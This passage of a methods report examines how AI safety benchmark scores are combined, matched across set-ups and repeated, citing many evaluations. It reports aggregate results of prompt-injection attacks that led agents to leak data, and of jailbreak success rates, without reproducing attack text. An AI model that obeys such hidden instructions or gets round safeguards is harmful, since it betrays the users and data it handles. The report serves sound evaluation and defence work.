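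Contreras also tested whether the models' averages differed by more than chance would explain. An analysis of variance compares the differences between the models' averages with the spread of scores within each model. The overall difference was significant (F(19, 180) = 1.68, *p* = .04). But no two models differed significantly in a follow-up test that corrects for comparing every possible pair, even though first and last place were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to having only ten scores per model.

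Another reason is that the analysis treats all of the spread across domains as noise, although much of it is shared by the models. Privacy was hard for every model and misinformation was easy for most. Redoing the calculation from the study's published figures, with the difficulty of each domain taken into account, raises F from 1.68 to about 6.4. With the same correction for multiple comparisons, models roughly 21 points apart would then differ significantly. The best and worst models would be clearly distinct, but the top six, within about 3 points of each other, would still be indistinguishable, so the data don't support an index that ranks them from first to sixth.

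### Whether to combine them at all

Some researchers conclude that safety should stay out of an overall score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of agents running on 15 models. They used "safety" to mean limiting the damage from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong refund, rather than resisting attackers. Their overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the other three dimensions.

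The researchers leave safety out of the combined score because violations are "a *tail phenomenon*", meaning that they are rare but potentially very harmful. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%, and good consistency scores would help to hide this in a combined number. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint instead. They suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use, as aviation authorities do before certifying an aircraft.

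Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because their safety score is an average too:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. The agent in the paper's own example, which commits serious violations in 1% of tasks, would score 0.99, enough for approval if the minimum were 0.95.

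The team's online dashboard includes a real case of a high safety score hiding severe violations. Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents that handled simulated airline bookings, with separate columns for accuracy, reliability, overall safety, compliance and harm. The agent in third place for safety scored 0.96 because it broke a rule in only about 5% of tasks, but its violations had an average severity of 0.79, the worst in the table. (Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in this version of the test, so these figures are approximate.) Readers can see the problem only because the dashboard shows severity separately. An effective hard constraint would have to limit the number of serious violations directly, and Rabanser and colleagues do also count violations by severity.

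Developers who publish composites often advise against relying on them alone. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which introduces a model for content safety, reports arithmetic means across benchmarks but advises readers to interpret them together with the separate results, because the tasks differ in difficulty and form.

Buyers who see only a dashboard of separate scores still have to combine them to choose a model, for example by deciding whether better data protection is worth more refusals. This informal judgement also uses weights, but nobody can inspect them, and they may shift to favour whichever model the buyer already preferred. A published formula at least applies the same trade-offs to every model.

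This is a good argument for having an explicit rule, but not for the arithmetic mean in particular. Buyers can also set a floor, rejecting any model with an unacceptable weakness, and then compare the rest. For a safety index, giving a plain average only to the models that pass seems easier to defend than giving one to every model, as long as the separate scores are still shown.

### What social choice theory rules out

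Index makers who distrust averages could rank the models on each dimension and combine only the rankings. They would then avoid having to decide whether a point on data protection is worth as much as a point on prompt injection. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a system to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine their members' preferences, have found strict limits on what voting rules can do.

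One natural rule is to compare the models in pairs and rank the one that wins on more dimensions higher. In the made-up table, A beats B on three of the four dimensions, while A ties with C and B ties with C at two dimensions each. These results are inconsistent, because if A and B both tie with C, they should also tie with each other.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined results for 23 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In formal logic, they ranked three of the models by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no overall ranking can agree with all three results. The researchers searched through different sets of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

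Ranking models by their average rank across the dimensions avoids cycles, but adding a model can change the order of the others. In the made-up table, A has an average rank of 1.75, C has 2.0 and B has 2.25. Suppose the evaluators add Model D, with 96 for prompt injection, 40 for data protection, 70 for refusing harmful requests and 60 for answering harmless ones. D is worse than C on every dimension, so no buyer has a reason to choose it. But D beats A on two dimensions, so A's average rank becomes 2.25 while C's stays at 2.0. C takes first place from A although neither model's scores have changed.

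Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they compared 15 models on world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Adding one model reversed the order of other models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this type has some such flaw. For three or more models and two or more dimensions, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

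- It produces a consistent overall ranking for any possible combination of rankings on the separate dimensions.
- If every dimension puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single dimension always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how each dimension orders those two.

Majority voting fails the first condition, and average rank fails the last.

The theorem does not apply to an arithmetic mean of scores on a fixed scale, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Adding Model D would leave the averages of A, B and C unchanged. With min-max scaling, adding a model could change the other models' averages if it had the highest or lowest score on any dimension. Using a mean also requires the evaluators to decide what a point on each dimension is worth, which rankings were meant to avoid.

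Zhang and Hardt also measured the stability of seven existing benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They compared each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies between its tasks, with its sensitivity to irrelevant changes. Such changes include adding weak models and altering the metric in ways that shouldn't matter, according to the page for their software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024). They found that the rankings of more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

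The main reason to combine several safety tests is that they rank models differently, but the trade-off between diverse tests and stable rankings suggests that the combined ranking will be least stable when the tests differ most. An index maker could get a steadier ranking by choosing tests that agree with each other, but the extra tests would then add little information.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real results may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed along a line so that, for each measure, models rank highest at one point and lower the further they are from it. This condition held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they examined.

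Their measures concerned accuracy and efficiency, so the share may differ for safety. Some safety dimensions might meet the condition. If models ranged from very permissive to very cautious, the cautious ones would do best on tests of harmful requests and the permissive ones on tests of harmless requests. The made-up table doesn't meet the condition, though, because with three models one of them must never come last, and each model in the table comes last on at least one dimension.

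## Giving every model the same tasks and the same set-up

Comparing models by weighted averages makes sense only if a score of 80 means the same thing for every model. This requires evaluators to give every model the same items and run them in the same way, or at least to report any differences. Using the same items is easy when one team does all the testing. Matching the set-up is harder because some models run only on their developers' servers, and outsiders cannot change the same settings on every model.

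### Shared items

Suppose that two models each pass about 90% of 200 items. The gap between their pass rates is uncertain, since a different set of 200 items could have given a different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of this uncertainty. It is the square root of

(var A + var B − 2 × cov) / *n*.

Here *n* is the number of items, and var A and var B are the variances of the two models' results, with each pass counted as 1 and each failure as 0. At a pass rate of 90%, each variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The covariance, cov, is positive if the models tend to fail the same items.

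If each model gets its own 200 items, the covariance is zero and the standard error of the gap is √(0.18/200), or 3.0 points. If the models share the items and their results correlate at 0.5, the covariance is 0.045 and the standard error falls to √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points. Evaluators would need 400 separate items per model to get the same standard error. A gap must be nearly twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means about 4.2 points on shared items and 5.9 on separate ones.

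Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise because a hard item lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out when evaluators subtract one score from the other. Only items that one model passed and the other failed affect the gap, and in this example there are about 18 of them out of 200. If the models' failures were unrelated, there would be about 36, and using the same items for both models would not improve precision.

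Evaluators also lose the gain if they keep only the averages, because computing the covariance requires each model's result on each item. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* tested 12 models on the same prompts, but its test for differences between cities compares only the average result of each run. The paper describes a paired analysis over prompts as the natural next step and as likely to be more powerful.

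A suite can also be less informative than its size suggests if its items are related. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, built 328 test cases for agents out of 76 office tasks, so many cases share the same files and goal. They estimated uncertainty by resampling tasks rather than cases, which avoids treating the 328 related cases as independent evidence.

### Scores from different tests

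An index maker who can't test every model may use published results instead. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, did this for ten models and seven indicators, using developers' own reports, public safety reports and independent benchmarks. They put every value on a scale where higher is better, but warn that this does not make the testing methods equivalent. They flag 13 of the 70 values as estimates, but a second table, which records where the values came from, labels 27 as estimated and another five as a mixture of reported and estimated figures.

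The missing data matter most for the indicator of how well a model withstands 100 attack attempts. Llama 4 leads with 0.52, Mistral Large 3 is second with 0.48, and Claude Opus 4.5 is fourth with 0.37. According to the second table, only Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 have a directly reported value for this indicator, so the scores for Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are estimates. Ulurmak and Kurban call the exercise an illustration, not a ranking. They also say that no single method in the studies they reviewed both covered several dimensions of safety and was applied consistently to all ten models.

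Leaving one test out of a model's average can change the ranking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares six models using four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a mixture of XSTest and a similar test for over-refusal, and a test of sycophancy. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average, 89.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 85.2%. But Gemini's average excludes sycophancy, by far the hardest of the four tests, because Gringras has no Gemini data for it, as the paper states. Opus scored 49% on that test. On the three benchmarks that both models took, Opus averages about 94%, compared with Gemini's 89.6%.

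### Answer format

Small differences in how evaluators present the same items can affect the results. Gringras's earlier account of the same study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes an exercise from late 2024 in which government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a maths test on the same model. They used the same style of prompt but got different results. Together they traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of its replies.

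Gringras then measured how answer format affects safety test scores. Five models answered 220 items twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as open-ended questions without the options. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, except in the last two rows, which show the percentage of correct answers on knowledge tests that Gringras included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
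|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring changed along with the format. These differences therefore do not show that removing the options made the models safer. The knowledge tests are some evidence that the judge was not simply lenient, because a lenient judge would have raised those scores too. Some samples are small, with only 30 items from TruthfulQA and ten about AI.

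The difference can distort an index whichever part of the method caused it. If evaluators took one model's sycophancy score from a multiple-choice test and another's from an open-ended test, the second model could gain about 20 points without behaving any better. At a weight of 1/4, that would add 5 points to its index score, whereas the three made-up models in the first section are all within 1.5 points of each other.

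The extraction software can also go wrong. In the earlier account, the BBQ difference was 16.2 points, more than three times the revised figure, because the multiple-choice score was much lower. The same account describes a bug in extracting multiple-choice answers that created a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only a manual check of answers against scores revealed the error.

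### Instructions and harnesses

In use, a model often works inside a larger program that gives it instructions, splits up its tasks or runs its tools. Gringras's main experiment compared asking models questions directly with using three such programs, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The average safety score fell by only 0.8 points with a program that has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and by the same amount with one that has several copies of the model work together.

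The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model (a worker), and merges the answers. The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered an open-ended question and the last step had to match their answers to the options. Much of the drop may therefore come from the test rather than the models. According to the earlier account, giving the options back to the workers recovered 40% to 89% of the loss.

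The effect also differed a lot between models. The table gives average safety scores for the five models tested on all four benchmarks. The map-reduce scores are calculated from the changes that Gringras reports.

| Model | Asked directly | With map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | −6.1 |
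| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 67.9% | +0.9 |

Llama 4 moved from last place to second. On sycophancy alone, it gained 18.8 points with map-reduce, while Opus lost 16.8. An evaluator therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from the other models' scores. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the testing software, which could have biased the results because Opus was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the average drop is 5.6 points.

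Gringras also estimated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks would separate the models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to tell whether this composite is useless or quite good, which is reason enough not to use it to decide whether to release a model.

The wording of instructions can affect scores. The earlier account reports that telling models to check their answers for bias lowered their BBQ scores, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The instructions led models to reconsider correct answers. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the revised paper changed other BBQ figures considerably, but an index maker would still be unwise to add a safety instruction for some models and not others.

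The most thorough comparison of agents is by Zhou and colleagues, who ran all 20 pairings of four harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and five models on the same 328 cases, for 6,560 runs in total. Each case gives the agent an ordinary office task and hides an attack in one place, such as a document, a web page or the agent's stored memory. Software then checks whether the agent did anything unsafe, such as leaking data. The agent did something unsafe in 68.0% of runs.

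No harness was safest for all five models. OpenClaw had the lowest rate of unsafe runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, while Hermes had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This rate excludes runs that ended safely without evidence that the agent had encountered the attack or defended against it. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of any model in all four harnesses, ranging from 58.0% with OpenClaw to 63.9% with Codex. A company using any of these harnesses could therefore rely on the ranking's first place, but it would need to know which model it will run before choosing a harness.

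Zhou and colleagues ran each case once, so some of the smaller differences between pairs could be random variation. Because the harnesses work differently, they defined "the same test" as the same task, files, attack content and rules for judging safety. They changed only what each harness needed to run, such as file locations, message formats and automatic replies to its permission requests. Each harness kept its own built-in instructions and permission rules, because those are part of what the comparison measures.

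The harness affects ordinary performance as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a score for each combination of model and agent program on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work at a computer's command line. An index could do the same, or run every model in one neutral harness. A neutral harness makes the table simpler, but the results may be a poor guide to a model that customers mostly use in its maker's own program.

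### Providers, versions and sampling settings

A closed model usually has one official endpoint (access point), but many companies host the same open-weight model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of answer quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The slowest responses took 2.9 times as long on the worst endpoint as on the best, which could affect any test with a time limit. An index that includes factual accuracy would probably show some of the same differences, although these are not safety results.

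Providers often run a model at reduced numerical precision, which saves memory but can change its answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 endpoints for 14 open models on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes each request to one of several providers. Providers declared precisions from 16 bits down to 4 bits per number, and some declared none. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that providers differ in how much text they let a model process. A long agent task could therefore fail with one provider and finish with another.

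A gateway may also switch providers partway through a test. By default, OpenRouter chooses a provider by availability, price and performance. Evaluators can prevent switching by fixing the provider, as *Forty Questions* did. *Forty Questions* also checked each endpoint by comparing its answers to 96 short questions with those from other providers of the same model. All 36,918 requests cost $7.20 in total, so index makers can afford such a check.

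A model's name alone doesn't identify its version, since a developer can update a model without renaming it. Developers can also withdraw models. Google had retired all of its Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025, so nobody outside the company can now repeat a test of them. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends recording model names together with the dates of the requests.

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. At zero the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values its choices vary more. The same paper ran each model at its default setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at a temperature of 1.0 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.7, while Phi-3.5-mini always chose the most likely word. Phi-3.5-mini was the most resistant of the small models to jailbreaks. 25.4% of attempts succeeded on it, compared with 53.8% on the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B.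 The paper acknowledges that the different settings could have contributed to this lead.

Evaluators can't always fix this by choosing one temperature for every model. Gringras couldn't set it for GPT-5.2, so repeated the main analysis without that model. The drop from map-reduce barely changed, at 7.4 points instead of 7.3. Leaving a model out is a good way to check a general finding, but it doesn't help an index maker who has to rank GPT-5.2. The realistic choices are then to run every model at its default temperature, which is also how most customers will use it, or to fix the temperature wherever possible and mark the exceptions.

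### Limits on time, memory and length

An agent's score depends partly on the computer evaluators provide to run it. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than at the strictest level.

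Raising resources to about three times the recommended level reduced crashes but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the affected tasks would have failed anyway. Most of this gain came above that level, where the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages and run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours some models, even though it is the same for all of them.

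The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another coding test, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of any lead below 3 points on such tests unless evaluators have documented and matched the set-up.

Anthropic measured success at coding, but stricter limits could have the opposite effect on a safety score. If evaluators count early failures as safe, limits that cause more of those failures could make an agent look safer.

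The same limit on reply length can also affect models differently. Because of a configuration error, Gringras applied a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) to set-ups that should have had 2,048. On the over-refusal test, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged final replies were at least 1,000 tokens long, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's. The limit could therefore have cut off Gemini's replies often but GPT-5.2's only rarely.

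One solution is to set limits so high that they rarely affect a model's results. Terminal-Bench did this in version 4.0, using Anthropic's method. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose settings that did not change the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran into limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the full test, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, and the maintainers had not turned on an option that allows longer replies.

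High limits are expensive and not always realistic. A company that gives its agent ten minutes per task may care more about how a model behaves in ten minutes than in eight hours. Evaluators can reasonably choose a high or low limit, provided they publish it and the number of attempts that reached it.

### Judges, dates and locations

A new version of the judge can change every score even if no model has changed. Gringras compared the main results with those from a simpler method that uses keywords to detect refusals. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An index maker who replaces a judge therefore has to apply the new one to all the models, including those tested earlier.

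This takes little work if the evaluators have stored the original answers. Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers to show how much work an update requires. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the models again because the tasks or the agent's environment have changed. If the second changes, they only have to grade the stored results again. If only the third changes, old results remain valid. A safety index could use the same system to show which scores can go in the same table.

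The timing of a test can also affect results when no model has been updated. Anthropic noticed that success rates on coding tests varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slowed the model's responses, though its engineers did not measure this formally. If evaluators test one model on Monday and another on Friday, they can't separate such effects from a real difference between the models. They can reduce this problem by testing all the models over the same period and mixing requests to different models.

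There is less evidence that location matters. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* sent identical jailbreak attempts through servers in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin, three times from each city. For DeepSeek-V3, the share that succeeded ranged from 10.4% in Berlin to 14.6% in Moscow. For each of the three models with results from all five cities, the differences between cities could be due to chance.

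The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, since the researcher was likely to detect a difference between one city and the others only if it was at least about 5 to 8 points. The researcher also reached all three models through OpenRouter, so their providers received the requests from that gateway and may never have known which city they came from. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested with direct requests, and its rates in Tokyo, Mumbai and San Francisco were between 8.8% and 10.1%. Google's free service was not available in Berlin, and two of three connection attempts from Moscow failed.

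Moscow had the highest success rate for all three of the other models. The same city would come top for all three only 4% of the time if location had no effect, but this is weak evidence because the researcher noticed the pattern after seeing the data. An earlier study cited in the paper found differences of up to 60% between locations in how models handled sensitive topics, but it varied the language together with the location and did not test jailbreaks. For an index based on English jailbreaks, it seems sufficient to send all requests from one place and report which place that was. Testing from several places would be more justified for an index of political or historical topics.

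### The bare model or the finished product

The makers of most closed models run safety filters on the same servers as the models, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether a filter counts as part of the model.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models on their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. The set-ups differ, but both follow from its stated aim of simulating how a "motivated actor" could use each model. Someone who wants help with a crime can leave the filter off an open-weight model but has to get past any filters on a closed one.

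This is a sensible way to find out which model is easiest to misuse. It is less useful to a company choosing the safest model for its own product, because the company can add a filter to an open-weight model. Suppose the made-up Model A is closed, so its scores already reflect its maker's filters, while evaluators tested Model B, which is open-weight, without a filter. A filter that stops three quarters of B's harmful answers would raise its score for refusing harmful requests from 80 to 95. If the filter also blocks 5% of the harmless requests that B now answers, B's score for answering harmless requests falls from 82 to 77.9. B's equal-weight average then rises from 81.0 to 83.7, above A's 81.75.

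The argument for testing the bare model is that a filter is a separate product, which a buyer can combine with many different models. A test without filters shows what the choice of model itself contributes, and what happens if the filter fails or somebody removes it. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says of companies that host an open-weight model themselves, "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Downloaded weights also don't change, so another team can repeat the test later. But few outsiders can test a closed model without its filters, so a ranking of bare models would mostly have to leave closed ones out.

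The argument for testing the product is that people use it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have their own instructions, tools and filters, which a test through a developer's programming interface (API) may not include. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ranges with the closest matching API models. Results on one were not a reliable guide to results on the other. Companies generally don't disclose the exact model version, so the researchers could not confirm that each pair used the same one. Some of the differences may therefore come from the model rather than the product around it.

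That uncertainty is typical of product tests. They show how safe a system is when it is tested, but not which part is responsible for the result, and the company can change any part afterwards. One model may also be used in hundreds of products, and no index can test them all.

Reporting results both with and without the filters and instructions would show how much they contribute, including how many harmless requests they block. This would cost about twice as much, and for closed models it would usually require the developer's cooperation. A cheaper option is to list each open-weight model twice, once on its own and once with a named, widely available filter. Readers worried about misuse could then compare closed models with unfiltered open ones, and companies choosing a model could compare them with the filtered versions. Listing both results seems better than listing either alone, because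 the two groups need different comparisons.

### Settings that a report has to state

To repeat a comparison, another team would need at least the following information:

- the exact name and version of each model, and the dates of the requests
- the endpoint and provider, with the numerical precision of open-weight models and whether a gateway could switch providers
- the version of the task suite, and any items or tests missing for a particular model
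- the answer format and the full text of all instructions, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message)
- the temperature and other sampling settings, whether the model reasons before it answers, and which settings the evaluators could not control
- the harness and its version, the tools and permissions it gives the model, and any changes made for particular models
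- the limits on time, processing power, memory and length of reply, with the number of attempts that reached each limit
- for memory, both the amount guaranteed to each task and the amount at which the system stops it
- which safety filters were active, as far as the evaluators know, and who supplied them
- the version of the judge, its instructions, and how it treats unusable answers
- the location from which the evaluators sent their requests
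- the number of runs, and every model's result on every item, or coded results if the items are secret

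## Repeating the tests: what a median of five runs shows and hides

Matching the set-up makes scores comparable, but they can still vary between runs. A model can refuse a request in one run and comply with it in the next, so a single run only samples its behaviour. One remedy is to run the task suite five times and report the median, which is the middle result. The median keeps one faulty run from distorting a model's score, but it can also hide occasional failures, and it can't make up for a suite with too few items.

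### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a number *y*ᵢ and converts these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(*y*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*y*ₙ/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so a temperature of zero should produce the same answer every time.

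Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between a model's best and worst runs. Newer models also vary, to different degrees. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero and found that the rate of exact matches between answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such differences affect an index only if they change the judge's verdict.

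Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a typical machine, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes between requests. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

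The lab's engineers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

When the engineers used the same order of sums for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can therefore get repeatable answers if they also keep the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*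 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the number or generation of chips can also change the answers, especially for reasoning models, because small differences can grow over their long chains of thought.

Repeatable answers help another team check a result, but they don't show how a model behaves for customers, who mostly use it on busy servers at a higher temperature. Outside evaluators of closed models don't control the server. In both cases, evaluators can learn how much the answers vary only by asking the same question more than once.

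### The median in computer testing

Testers of computer hardware use the median to deal with a similar problem. SPEC, a consortium that publishes standard speed tests, lets testers run each benchmark two or three times. Its software uses the slower time if there are two runs and the median if there are three. This rule applies to both its 2017 and 2026 processor tests. MLPerf, a set of machine-learning speed tests from MLCommons, measures training speed by dropping the fastest and slowest runs and averaging the rest, which is a compromise between a median and a mean.

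A median suits timings because most disturbances come from outside the thing being measured. If another program uses the processor during one run, that run will be slow for a reason that has little to do with the computer's own speed. But a rare unsafe answer comes from the model itself, and a customer could get the same answer. SPEC's rule for two runs is a better precedent here because it uses the worse result when there are too few runs to take a median.

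Examples from language-model testing are harder to find. Atil and colleagues report the median accuracy of ten runs, but also give figures for the best and worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues ran their agents five times on each task, but used the repeats to measure how consistent the agents were.

### What the median gains and what it costs

Suppose a model scores 90, 91, 89 and 90 in four runs, but in the fifth the judge malfunctions and marks most answers unsafe, giving a score of 20. The mean is 76 and the median is 90. Even if two of the five runs fail, the median stays within the range of the other three.

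Evaluators can also keep a faulty run from distorting a mean by finding it in the logs and repeating it. They need to decide beforehand what counts as a fault, or they could repeat only the runs whose results they dislike. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* gives a similar reason for fixing the whole protocol in advance, since an evaluator who can stop at any time may stop when a preferred result appears.

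If no run is faulty, the median is less precise than the mean. For a model whose run scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error with five runs would be *σ*/√5, or 0.45*σ*, for the mean, 0.48*σ* for MLPerf's method and 0.54*σ* for the median. The median of five is therefore about as precise as the mean of three or four runs, so evaluators who choose it lose the precision that at least one run would add, in exchange for protection against a faulty run.

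These figures are only a guide, because run scores may not be normally distributed. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on college mathematics 20 times each and found that both models' scores were far from normally distributed. If extreme scores are common, the median can be more precise than the mean.

An index maker also has to decide whether to take the median before or after combining the dimensions. Suppose a model is run five times and scored on four equally weighted dimensions. It scores 90 on each, except that each dimension falls to 50 in one run, a different run for each dimension. The median for every dimension is 90, so an index built from those medians is also 90. But in four of the five runs one dimension is at 50, which gives an index of 80 for that run. The median of the five run indices is therefore 80, and their mean is 82. Taking the median for each dimension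 first removes all four failures from the index.

### How a median hides occasional failures

The effect is strongest for single items. When an item can only pass or fail, the median of five results is a majority vote, so the item passes if the model behaved safely at least three times.

| Chance of failure in each run | Passes on the median of five | Fails at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
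| 1% | over 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 41.0% |
| 30% | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 16.3% | 99.8% |

If a model fails a task one time in ten, the median of five runs is a pass 99.1% of the time, although 41% of five-run sets contain a failure. The median can also understate the pass rate. If a model passes a task 30% of the time, the median is a pass only 16% of the time.

If a model fails each of 100 tasks one time in ten, the median of its total passes over five runs is about 90, which is also the true average. If evaluators take the median for each task first and then count the passes, the score is about 99. Both figures could appear in a table as "median of five runs", so evaluators have to state which method they used.

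The median of the total scores doesn't show which tasks are unreliable. GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 69% on college mathematics in one of the tests by Atil and colleagues. It answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one of the ten runs, but only 44% in all ten.

Five runs are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate on any one task. If a task fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

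*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model passes an item in all five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that item is still 45%. The bound falls to 14% after 20 runs without a failure, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. Five runs give a better estimate of the average failure rate over a large suite, because failures on any item count towards it. But if one item is a request for help with a nerve agent, a buyer may want to know the failure rate on that item.

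### Tests with 20 or 100 answers per prompt

To find out how often a model changes its mind about refusing, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. (A seed is the starting number for the random choices.) Another model then classed each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's answers in the most common class:

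*SSI* = (largest of the three counts)/20.

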